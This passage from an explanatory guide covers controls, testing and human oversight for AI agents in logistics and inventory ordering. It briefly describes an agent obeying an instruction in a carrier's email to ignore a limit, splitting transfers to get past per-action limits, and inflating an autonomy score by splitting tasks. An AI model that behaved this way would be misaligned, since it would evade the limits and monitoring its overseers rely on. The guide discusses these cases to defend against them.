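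A limit on total value per day reduces this exposure. If the company normally transfers about $20,000 of stock a day, a limit of $25,000 leaves some room for busy days and cuts the greatest exposure by three quarters, from $100,000. Anything above the limit goes to a supervisor. The limit should cover the combined total of all agents that do the same work, because four agents with $25,000 each would raise the exposure to $100,000 again. An agent could still get round the limit per action by splitting one $1,000 transfer into five, but the daily limit caps how much it can move that way. The same kind of limit applies to purchases, and the next section covers the measured effects of a budget limit.

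A limit on the number of actions per hour gives people time to notice a problem. OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends such limits in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to reduce the damage done before someone discovers a fault, but notes that they don't prevent damage. At 60 transfers an hour, the stock agent can put at most $12,000 of stock at risk in an hour. A supervisor who checks the screen every two hours could then find up to $24,000 of misplaced stock, close to the daily limit. If that is too much, the company can lower the hourly limit or check more often.

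### Enforce the limits outside the model

An agent would probably follow limits written into its instructions most of the time. But a language model reads those instructions as text, along with the emails and records it is working on. It can misread or forget a limit, or follow a line in a carrier's email telling it to ignore one. OWASP recommends putting authorisation in the systems that receive the agent's requests, so that they check every request against the company's rules. The TMS would then reject a request for a $350 van, whatever reasons the agent gave.

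The agent needs its own account in each system, with only the permissions its work requires. An account used only to look up stock shouldn't be able to change stock records, and one that moves dock appointments shouldn't be able to edit carrier contracts. The company also has to check what each connection can do. OWASP describes an assistant that only needs to read emails but uses an add-on that can also send them. In a warehouse, an agent with no permission to place orders in the ERP system could still email a supplier and ask for 24 pallets.

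IMDA adds that a person shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. Under that rule, a supervisor who can spend up to $500 would not be able to authorise an agent to spend $1,000.

Permissions in a WMS or TMS may be able to restrict who does what without keeping a running total of an agent's spending. A company can then put a small checking program between the agent and the other systems. *Agentao* (2026) describes one that responds to each proposed action by allowing it, asking a person or denying it. For a van, the program could work as follows:

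1. It checks that the agent's account may book vans and that the carrier is on the approved list. If either check fails, it refuses.
2. It compares the price with the $200 limit and sends anything higher to the planner.
3. It adds the price to the day's spending and counts the bookings in the past hour. If either number is too high, it also asks the planner.
4. It reserves the money, passes the booking to the TMS and records the result.

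The program has to reserve the money before it makes the booking. Otherwise, two requests that arrive at the same time could each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

A program needs a record of earlier actions to enforce limits that depend on them. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that checks each action before it happens and updates its record afterwards. The engine also shows the agent the current policy to help it plan actions that the engine will accept. Sapien starts a policy when a user's request arrives, so a daily total would probably need a separate counter that carries over between requests.

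Some limits should apply to the supervisor as well as the agent. In *Trident*, a user can approve some actions that the agent couldn't take alone, but neither the user nor the agent can change the administrator's outer limits. A supervisor at the distributor could approve the $350 van but not a $6,000 payment to an unknown company.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. In their hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks its permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. Narrower permissions or a fresh check on every payment would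 have limited the damage.

### Can a score for autonomy set the limits?

Permissions set an agent's authority but don't show how independently it works in practice. Trumpler and colleagues developed the Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment to measure this from records of the agent's tasks. It has three dimensions. Delegation means handing the agent a task to complete within set boundaries, consultation means asking for information or approval before going on, and collaboration means several people or agents share the planning and work.

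The score uses only the first two. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, and the consultation rate is the share for which it consulted someone. The formula is

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If an agent carries out ten tasks for a late truck, creates six of them itself and consults a supervisor on two, its rates are 0.6 and 0.2. With equal weights, it scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

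Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the Beer Game, a standard supply chain simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order from the firm above them. Every firm starts with 16 units and pays €1 for each unit it holds and €2 for each unit it fails to deliver on time. Orders take two weeks to arrive, shipments take another two, and a game lasts ten weeks. An agent ran each firm. In each run, the researchers instructed one firm's agent to work at one of five levels of autonomy, from leaving all decisions to the user to working alone, and kept the other three at the middle level. They ran each level twelve times for each of the four firms, for a total of 240 runs.

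| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost as the score rises from 0 to 1 | p-value of that change | Average share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 | 82% |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 | 57% |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 | 64% |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 | 29% |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real one, and has nothing to do with the p in the approval formula.)

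Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy helped the upstream firms, which are nearer the factory, and harmed the downstream firms, which are nearer the customer. They suggest that upstream firms face more uncertainty because small changes in customer demand grow into larger swings in orders further up the chain. An agent that plans for itself may cope better with that uncertainty. Downstream firms see customer demand directly and may benefit from closer human oversight.

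The evidence for this is weak. Only the distributor's and retailer's results are statistically significant at the usual level of 0.05, and neither would be significant after a common correction for testing four firms, which lowers that level to 0.0125. Most runs also had high autonomy scores, averaging 0.83, so the results provide little information about agents with low autonomy.

A bigger problem is that the simulated user approved every request, so consulting it could never correct a mistake. The test therefore can't show whether human oversight would have helped the retailer. The differences in cost may come from the wording of the instructions, which also changed how the agents planned.

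All four firms also performed poorly. The agents' goal was to meet at least 95% of demand, but the retailer met 29%. Much of the shortfall was outside its control. Customers wanted 24 units in the first three weeks, the retailer started with 16, and an order placed in week one couldn't arrive before week five. This test doesn't justify giving a factory's agent more authority than a shop's.

The score is also unsuitable for setting limits because of how it is calculated. It counts every task equally, so an agent that consults someone about a $5 label but not a $5,000 order scores the same as one that does the reverse. An agent can also raise its score by dividing work into smaller tasks. If the late-truck agent splits its own six tasks into twelve and still consults the supervisor on two, its score rises from 0.7 to about 0.81, although it has no more freedom. A planner who approves everything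 without reading it lowers the score as much as a careful one does.

The score could still be useful as a warning. If an agent consulted people on 20% of its tasks in March and 5% in April, with the same permissions and similar work, the company should find out why. Trumpler and colleagues recommend this kind of continuous monitoring. They describe the score as a measure of how decisions are made, separate from how good they are.

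### Widen, narrow or withdraw authority

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents little autonomy at first and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or reduce it. Rajah & Tann describe how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants. GovTech first allowed them only for its own staff and on low-risk systems, with no outside tools, while it built central logging and tested the system against attacks. A logistics company could similarly start an agent on dock appointments at one site.

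To justify widening an agent's authority, a company needs a record of the agent handling the same kind of decision. A hundred good bookings of $100 vans are weak evidence that the agent should be allowed to hire $400 vans, which it may need in more complicated situations. The company can collect better evidence by having the agent propose the larger bookings for a planner to approve or reject. For each proposal, it should record what the agent proposed, the information the agent had, the planner's decision and the result. A proposal that the planner rejected for good reason counts as an error, and so does an approved one that turned out badly.

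The approval formula gives an idea of how long this takes. With d = 70% and c = $3, approving a decision that could lose $400 costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.1%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company needs about 280 decisions in a row without an error. An agent that moves 20 dock appointments a day makes that many decisions in two weeks, although two quiet weeks don't show how it would do in December. An agent that proposes two $400 vans a week would need almost three years. It therefore usually makes sense to keep approval for uncommon decisions, especially as approving two a week costs little.

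A new language model, different instructions or a change to the warehouse management system can alter the error rate, so the company should record the versions in use and treat older results with caution after an update. Problems are also easier to trace if the company changes only one limit at a time.

A company should narrow an agent's authority when errors are more frequent, more damaging or slower to appear than it assumed. If recounts find that 6% of the agent's stock corrections are wrong when the distributor expected 2%, it can lower the limit from two pallets to one or require approval until it finds the cause. It doesn't need to wait for 280 decisions, because restricting an agent for a week takes some staff time, while waiting for statistical certainty could let hundreds of wrong counts into the WMS. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest rules that automatically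 restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

The company should withdraw the agent's authority altogether if an action gets past a limit that the software was supposed to enforce, if someone else may be controlling the agent's account, or if the logs no longer show what the agent did. This applies regardless of the agent's error rate, because the company can't rely on its controls or its record. If the account loses the power to make changes but keeps read access, the agent can still prepare proposals for staff.

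A company can remove authority that an agent doesn't use, even if nothing has gone wrong. OWASP gives the example of a tool that developers tried and dropped but that the agent can still use. If the distributor's agent hasn't hired a van in six months, the planner can take over that decision with almost no extra work.

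## Testing an agent before it orders stock on its own

Ordering stock is harder to test than moving a dock appointment. The results of an order take weeks to appear and depend on what other firms order in the meantime. A language model may also place a different order each time it faces the same situation. Researchers study these problems in the Beer Game, a supply chain simulation from business schools that Trumpler and colleagues also used to test their autonomy score. In one 2026 study, AI agents' supply chain costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams, but the agents' worst runs cost about twice their average. A company that tests an agent once, or looks only at its average, could miss those runs.

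### How the Beer Game works

The chain runs from a factory through a distributor and a wholesaler to a retailer, which sells beer to customers. Each week, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor each order cases from the firm above them, and the factory decides how many to make. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a firm owes but can't deliver costs $1 a week. The four firms share the goal of minimizing the chain's total cost.

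In the beer game, only the retailer knows what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. In a typical version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the goods arrive two weeks after they ship, so a firm that runs short waits about three weeks for more beer. According to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a Harvard Business Review article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Jay Forrester developed the game in the 1950s to explain swings in production at General Electric.

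A small example shows where such swings come from. Suppose each firm tries to have one week's sales in stock or on order, and takes the latest order it received as a week's sales. Every order reaches the next firm in the same week. Customers have been buying four cases a week, and in week 2 they start buying five. The retailer replaces the five cases it sold and adds one to its stock, so it orders six. The wholesaler's sales have now risen from four to six, so it replaces six, adds two and orders eight.

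| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Customers bought one extra case a week, and the factory went from making 4 cases to making 20 and then none for two weeks. This growth in swings up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers often measure it by dividing the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of a firm's orders over time by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means the firm's orders swing more than demand does.

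Delays make the effect worse, because a firm that waits three weeks for goods needs enough stock to last three weeks. In the example, the retailer would then order eight cases in week 2, and the wholesaler would order 20. People add to the problem by forgetting what they have already ordered. A player who is short of beer orders ten cases, sees none arrive the next week and orders ten more.

### Agents against student teams

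In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to agents built on the same language model. Each agent received its own firm's stock, unfilled orders, incoming order and latest delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers compared the agents with 12 teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

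The 80% saving comes from 20-week games. The best configuration used Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, with a limit on each agent's budget and with current customer demand shared among all four firms. It averaged $652, against $3,207 for the students. (An appendix labels the model Qwen2.5 3B, so anyone repeating the test would first have to establish which one it was.)

The agents look better against the student average than against a typical team because a few expensive games raised the average. The average excludes one team that ran up costs of $208,920, but the other 11 teams' costs still ranged from $695.50 to $8,784.50, with a median of $1,735. The best agent configuration's costs were 62% lower than the median team's but only 6% lower than the best students'. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, averaged $2,142 without a budget limit or shared demand, a third below the student average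 but 23% above the median.

Students are a reasonable substitute for managers, since earlier studies that Long and colleagues cite found similar results for both groups. But a company that already orders stock with a formula needs to know whether the agent beats the formula, and comparing the agent with people can't show that.

### Thirty runs of the same game

The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand and instructions each time, to see how steady the agents were. The table shows the results for runs without a budget limit or shared demand.

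| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

Qwen's average cost almost matched the $1,582.50 that the best student team spent at that length, but Qwen's worst run cost 80% more than its average. A company goes through each year only once, so it can't count on getting the average result of 30 attempts.

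Long and colleagues call the spread of this instability through the chain "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares one firm's orders from week to week within a game. Agent bullwhip compares the orders that a firm places in the same week of repeated games. For two neighbouring firms, the measure is

Ψ = variance of the upstream firm's order across runs ÷ variance of the downstream firm's order across runs.

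A value above 1 means that the instability grew between the two firms. Suppose four identical games produce these orders in week 15:

| Run | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Variance | 1 | 9 | 36 |

Ψ is 9 between the retailer and the wholesaler and 4 between the wholesaler and the distributor. All three firms order eight cases on average, so checking only the averages would show no difference between them.

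Instability also grows over time within a firm. If an agent orders two extra cases in week 3 of one run, it has different stock in week 6 and makes a different decision then. In a further test, customers bought exactly four cases every week, so customer demand could not cause differences between runs. The orders still differed, most of all at the upstream firms and in later weeks.

### Budgets, shared information and votes

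Long and colleagues tried several ways to make the agents steadier and lower their costs. In the 20-week games, giving each agent a budget it couldn't exceed cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. The limit stops an agent with empty shelves from placing an enormous order, which the next firm up the supply chain would treat as a jump in sales.

Qwen gained little from a budget in the shorter game but more in a longer one. Over 25 weeks, a budget of twice total customer demand cut its average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The researchers could choose that limit because they knew the demand in advance. A company has to estimate demand, and too low a budget would leave shelves empty in a busy season.

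Telling every agent what customers had bought that week also helped, with savings of 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama and 7% for Qwen. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone. Information about stock and goods in transit, which helps people, brought the agents little benefit and often increased the bullwhip effect.

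Other experiments had different results on that last point. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each of their chains 32 times. In the chain run by GPT-5, sharing every firm's stock and unfilled orders cut the average variance of orders from 31.4 to 13.7, but the median only fell from 13.9 to 11.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from fewer runs with extreme variation in orders. More data may help or harm an agent, so a company has to test its agent with the exact data it plans to supply.

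The wording of an agent's instructions also needs testing. Long and colleagues replaced the goal of minimising total cost with the more specific goal of minimising a weighted average of the costs of unfilled orders and stock. They describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their table shows Qwen's average cost rising from $728 to $1,236.

Majority voting is a common way to make a language model's answers more consistent. The researchers asked the model for each order 10 times in one test and 100 times in another, and used the most frequent answer. The runs didn't become more alike in either test, or when the researchers used the median answer instead.

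Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it can't correct one that the model makes most of the time. Suppose a firm is short 20 cases of beer and 12 are already on the way, so it should order 8. If the model overlooks the cases in transit and answers 20 in seven tries out of ten, voting makes 20 an even more likely result. If its answers are split almost evenly between 8 and 20, the winning answer changes from run to run. Stock levels then differ between runs, so later votes concern different situations.

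Even a vote that removed most of the randomness would leave some for the chain to amplify. The paper includes a proof of this for a simplified chain, in which firms forecast demand from past orders and add some random error to their stock targets. If σ² is the variance of that error at every firm, the variance across runs at the k-th firm from the customer is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

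Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The variance is then 2σ² at the retailer and at least 56σ² at the factory. If voting cut σ² by 90%, the factory's variance could still be 5.6 times the original σ², almost three times the retailer's variance without voting.

### Training the agents together

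Further training worked better than voting. The researchers had Qwen play groups of simulated games, compared the costs and adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. One model learned from all four firms' experience, and a separate copy then ran each firm using only that firm's information. Demand was random in the training games, but in the test it jumped from four cases to eight.

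| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Budget limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained on all four roles | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Training produced the lowest average. The budget limit achieved about 55% of training's improvement in the average and 86% of its improvement in the worst run. This result matters to companies that rent a model and can't retrain it, or that don't have cost data from the other firms in their supply chain. Combining the two methods added little.

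The researchers also trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs. Orders varied slightly less between runs, but the extreme orders remained and the average cost was higher than without training. A retailer can reduce its own shortages by ordering far too much, and a model trained only as a retailer never learns how this affects the factory.

The successful version also scored each decision by the later costs of the firm that made it, so selfish goals don't fully explain the failure. The main difference is that the successful version trained a single model on data from every position in the chain. To train an agent this way, a distributor and its suppliers would have to pool their records, and many would refuse.

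### Tests of newer models

The three models in the 30-run test date from 2025. Newer ones do better on some measures, but not consistently.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it includes an ordering formula. The supply chain in the paper runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with orders placed daily. The formula sets each day's order to bring a firm's stock, plus goods on the way and minus unfilled orders, back to a fixed target. For most firms the target is 20 units, with 16 for expected sales over the four days an order takes and 4 in reserve.

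In normal weather, none of the four models they tested produced a bullwhip effect. All four chains still cost more than the formula:

| Model | Extra cost over the formula in normal weather | Further cost when the chain receives typhoon warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | $17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | $62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | $169 |

The last column is per 40-day game, with the simulation's cost units shown as dollars. The formula cost $593 in normal weather. The two Claude chains cost more mainly because they held more stock. An agent can order very steadily and still waste money, so these chains would pass a test that measures only swings in orders.

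The warnings put the chance of the port closing at 50%, then revised it to 70% or 30% four days later. A three-day closure would cut off 12 units, so a 50% warning justifies ordering at most about six extra units, and only at the importer, which the port supplies. Three of the four chains ordered two to four times as much extra stock as a formula based on this reasoning, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. Each model played only ten patterns of demand, so the extra cost is clearly distinguishable from chance only for the two Claude models. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the losses.

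Like people playing the Beer Game, Sonnet's agents gave too little weight to goods already on the way. At the retailer, they ordered slightly more when more was coming. Sonnet's importer agent also increased its orders while the port was closed, although nothing could arrive until it reopened.

Smaller models did worse in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a similar game with 12 rounds and a fire at the supplier in half of the games. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and orders at the far end of the chain varied 13 to 179 times as much. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then ordered in large batches, although the game has no fixed charge per order that would make batches cheaper.

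Repeating these games could reverse their results. GPT-6 Luna, one of the three models, had a bullwhip ratio at the supplier of 8 in one game with a fire and 134 in another with identical demand. The fire appeared to make swings at the factory about six times larger in one set of games but made almost no difference in the other.

Amar also found a fault in the test. When a model failed to answer, the software recorded an order of zero. In the first round this happened in 22 of 288 decisions for one model, and the missing answers looked like erratic ordering. A company could make the same mistake in live use. If the model provider's rate limit blocked an answer, the software might order no stock that week without alerting anyone.

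The software around the model also matters. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays the retailer while fixed formulas run the other three firms. When several copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed each decision, the cost was about 19,400, the lowest of nine methods. The same method with GPT-4.1 had the highest cost, about 54,700.

Another solution is to have the model write an ordering rule once and let ordinary software apply it. The rule gives the same order whenever the numbers are the same. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* notes that newer models often apply a standard formula anyway, raising stock to a target level. The model can still write different rules on different attempts. According to *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), repeated requests to GPT-5.6 Sol produced rules whose costs differed by less than 1.3 percentage points for two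 simpler stock problems and by 6.8 points for chains of several firms. But a company can test ten rules, keep the best and know exactly what it has installed. The agent can then read suppliers' emails and pass the new delivery dates to the rule.

### What the game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one supplier for each firm and one decision a week. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, manages more than 10 million products in thousands of warehouses. Those products share limited shelf space, trucks and money. Buyers can also change supplier, pay for faster delivery or offer a substitute, which the game does not allow.

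The game's records are also always right, so good results don't show how an agent would handle a wrong stock count or an unclear email from a supplier.

Language models may also have been trained on text about the game. Long and colleagues tell each agent that it is playing the Beer Distribution Game, and they use the game's standard jump in customer demand, from four cases to eight. Joo and colleagues never mention the game in their instructions, to reduce the chance that a model reproduces published advice about it.

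In practice, an agent would usually run one firm and trade with others run by people and formulas. Results from four copies of one model, including the earlier test of autonomy scores, may not apply there. The game is a good test of whether an agent accounts for goods in transit, over-orders when stock runs out or behaves differently on a second attempt. A company needs its own records to find out whether the agent would save money.

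### Replay past cases, many times

The first stage of a test plan runs the agent on past decisions, so nothing it does reaches a live system. The paper distributor takes last year's orders and gives the agent only what the planner knew on each date, leaving out later deliveries and sales. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a version of this test that gives an agent the recorded answers from other systems and compares its conclusions with earlier ones.

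If the planner ordered 24 pallets in March and the agent orders 48 in a simple replay, last year's records no longer show how much paper would have been in stock in April. To test ordering, the company therefore needs a simulation that starts each week from the results of the agent's earlier orders and takes only customer demand and delivery times from the records. Long and colleagues recommend putting agents into a company's digital twin (a software copy of its operations) if it has one. The company also needs to correct the sales records for weeks when the paper ran out, because customers may have wanted more than they could buy.

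The test cases should include quiet weeks as well as weeks with problems. Joo and colleagues advise testing agents on false alarms and checking whether firms unaffected by a disruption stock up anyway. The distributor could also add a late truck, a wrong stock count and a customer who doubles an order once. The most expensive mistake is ignoring stock that is already on the way. A simple test is to show the agent the same situation twice, with ten more pallets on the way the second time, and check that it orders less.

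The company then repeats every case with nothing changed. If one run in 20 goes badly wrong, five runs will miss the problem 77% of the time, and 30 runs will miss it 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since the model time for Amar's entire experiment cost less than $1. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious.

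For each run, the company should record the total cost, the largest order and every request that its limits blocked. It should count failed answers separately from decisions to order nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses a similar amount of computing each time, because varying steps make its work harder to audit.

### Set pass marks before the first run

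*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* advises setting the minimum acceptable results in advance and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. Otherwise, a team that likes the agent can lower the standard after seeing the results, and a good average can hide a terrible run.

Suppose the distributor's present formula costs $1,500 a year for paper. That is $600 for placing 12 orders, $600 for ordinary storage and $300 for reserve stock and late deliveries. Its pass marks, again with invented figures, could be:

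| Measure over 60 simulated years | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Average cost | At most $1,425, or 5% below the formula |
| Most expensive run | At most $1,800 |
| Largest single order | At most 48 pallets |
| Average extra cost of a false warning | At most $50 |
| Failed or unreadable answers | Under 1%, all passed to the planner |

An agent that averages $1,300 but has one run at $4,000 fails, while one that averages $1,420 with a worst run of $1,700 passes if it meets the other marks. The first agent is cheaper on average, but its worst run costs $2,500 more than the formula, as much as the agent saves in 12 average years. The company must also set the number of runs, because the worst of 200 will usually be worse than the worst of 60.

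The company should test the agent with its real spending and order limits switched on, since it would install them with the agent. A second set of runs without the limits shows how much the results depend on them. If every few months the agent tries to order 300 pallets and the limit stops it, the company should fix the agent before relying on the limit.

### Run the agent beside staff

An agent that passes can move to parallel running, often called shadow mode. It reads live data from the WMS and ERP system through a read-only account and records what it would order, while the planner still places the real orders.

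Live conditions reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for embodied agents, which control robots and similar machines. Isolated tests caught 60% of the detected faults, and parallel running caught the other 40%. One type of fault, in which the software kept retrying unstably, appeared only under live timing. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be an agent that reads the stock count ten minutes before the WMS updates it.

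But parallel running can't replace the simulation. Each morning the agent starts from stock that the planner's orders created, so it never faces the results of its own mistakes. Instability that builds up over several weeks, as in the Beer Game, won't appear in a parallel run.

When the agent and the planner place different orders, the agent isn't necessarily wrong. A second planner can judge both orders without knowing who made which, and the distributor can later check them against what customers bought. The trial also has to cover enough orders. If the distributor orders printer paper monthly, a six-week trial would include only one or two orders of it, but a trial of 200 products ordered that often would include about 280 orders.

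After that, the agent can start placing real orders for a few products at one site. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance. The distributor might return ordering to its formula if any product reaches three months of stock, or if the agent fails to respond twice in a week. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers software that learns by trial and error, advises full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old system. For the distributor, that means switching the agent off on an ordinary working day and checking that the formula counts every pallet the agent has already ordered.

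## Overseeing an agent before, during and after it acts

Baek, Fu and colleagues found in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) that people who see an AI's advice and then make the final decision can order stock better than the AI does alone. This supports requiring human approval before an agent acts, but the people in the experiment considered only one product at a time. A planner with thousands of products has a few seconds for each, so many companies will let an agent carry out most of its decisions and look for the bad ones afterwards. That works only if the records are reliable and somebody reads them in time to undo a mistake.

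### What a formula and a language model each contribute

Baek and colleagues first compared ordering methods without human involvement on InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 simulated problems. Each problem covers one product for about 50 periods. In 600 of them, demand follows the 2019 sales of H&M fashion products, and the other 720 use invented demand with jumps, trends or seasons. Deliveries are immediate in a third of the problems and take four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to arrive after one period, two periods, three periods or not at all.

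The standard formula sets a target for stock in each period. If d is average demand so far, s is its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) and L is the promised lead time, then

target = (1 + L) × d + z × √(1 + L) × s.

The first part covers expected sales until the order arrives, and the second is a reserve in case customers buy more than usual. The number z is 0.84 if a missed sale loses four times as much as it costs to store an item for one period, and it rises as missed sales become more expensive. The order is the target minus the goods in stock and on the way, up to a maximum of d + 1.64s, which prevents a burst of sales from triggering an enormous order.

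Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 shirts a week with a standard deviation of 25, and deliveries take four weeks. The target is 500 + 47 = 547 shirts. With 120 in stock and 380 on the way, the shop orders 47. If it had only 300 in stock and on the way, the gap would be 247, but the formula would cap the order at 141.

A method's score is its profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever storing a leftover item, which no method could realistically achieve. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

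| Method | All 1,320 problems | The 440 problems with unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Language model that sees the formula's order and can override it | 0.538 | 0.385 |

About four fifths of the combined method's advantage over the formula comes from the problems with unreliable deliveries. The formula assumes that every order arrives, so in one case it counted 936 items as on the way and recommended ordering nothing. The language model excluded several long-overdue shipments, which reduced the count to 390, and ordered 210. Ordinary software could also write off any order that is several weeks late, and adding that rule to the formula would probably reduce the model's advantage.

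The model also adds knowledge about products and dates, such as when people buy swimwear. When deliveries were reliable, the best results came from having the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. On the H&M products, this scored 0.537, compared with 0.525 when the model could override the formula and 0.486 for the formula alone.

The formula contributes accurate arithmetic and doesn't react to every change in sales. In one problem, demand averaged about 100 but reached 145 in a single period. The model forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, as if the rise would last, but demand was 115 and then 89. The model working alone also responded little to costs. As missed sales became more expensive relative to storage, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the model.

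The benefit of combining a model with the formula depends on the model. GPT-5 mini's score barely changed, from 0.460 alone to 0.461 with the formula, apparently because it tended to ignore the formula's recommendation.

### People with the final say

In the second part of the study, 69 people in a classroom played three ordering problems based on real sales of a swimsuit, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Each person was to play all three, with a different form of help each time, in random combinations. The AI in this table is a language model that can override the formula:

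| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation and the AI's advice and reasons | 0.534 |
| The AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| The AI alone | 0.482 |

People who made the final decision with the AI's advice did better than the AI alone, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They helped most visibly with the trousers, where a quarter of the orders never arrived. The AI sometimes missed this, and people ordered more than it advised. With the blazer, they ordered less than the AI in summer and more as autumn approached. The model adds the same sort of judgement to the formula, but people and the model don't always make the same mistakes.

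Guidance every four periods scored well below giving people the final say, and that difference is also very unlikely to be due to chance. There is no sign that the guidance helped. The AI scored higher without it, at 0.482, but this doesn't show that the guidance did harm, because Baek and colleagues didn't test the difference and the margins of error overlap (0.446 to 0.482 with guidance, 0.475 to 0.489 without).

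One likely reason is that the guidance was vague. One participant told the AI to "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving", without saying how much to order. A person with the final say can enter an exact quantity, such as 140. Guidance can also come too late, because the AI may place several orders between pauses.

The experiment didn't directly compare approval with monitoring. Participants with the final say chose a quantity themselves, which takes more thought than pressing "accept" or "reject". Those who gave guidance couldn't cancel individual orders, as a supervisor with a right to intervene could. No participant reviewed a report and reversed an action. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it.

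The statistical tests show that another group of similar people would probably get similar results on the same three products, but three is too few to tell much about other products. Results differed even among these three. Baek and colleagues estimated how much people gained over the AI alone or the same person with only the formula, whichever did better. The average gain was 0.048 for the swimsuit, 0.022 for the trousers and −0.012 for the blazer, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

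The averages also don't show differences between people. At least 30% of participants gained from having the final say and the AI's advice on the blazer, and at least 60% did on the swimsuit. No participant played the same problem both with and without the advice, so the researchers worked out these minimums by comparing the spread of scores in the two groups. Suppose, for example, that 70% of people would score 0.5 or less with the better of the two alternatives, but only 40% would score that low with the final say and the AI's advice. At least 30% of people must then have gained from the combination.

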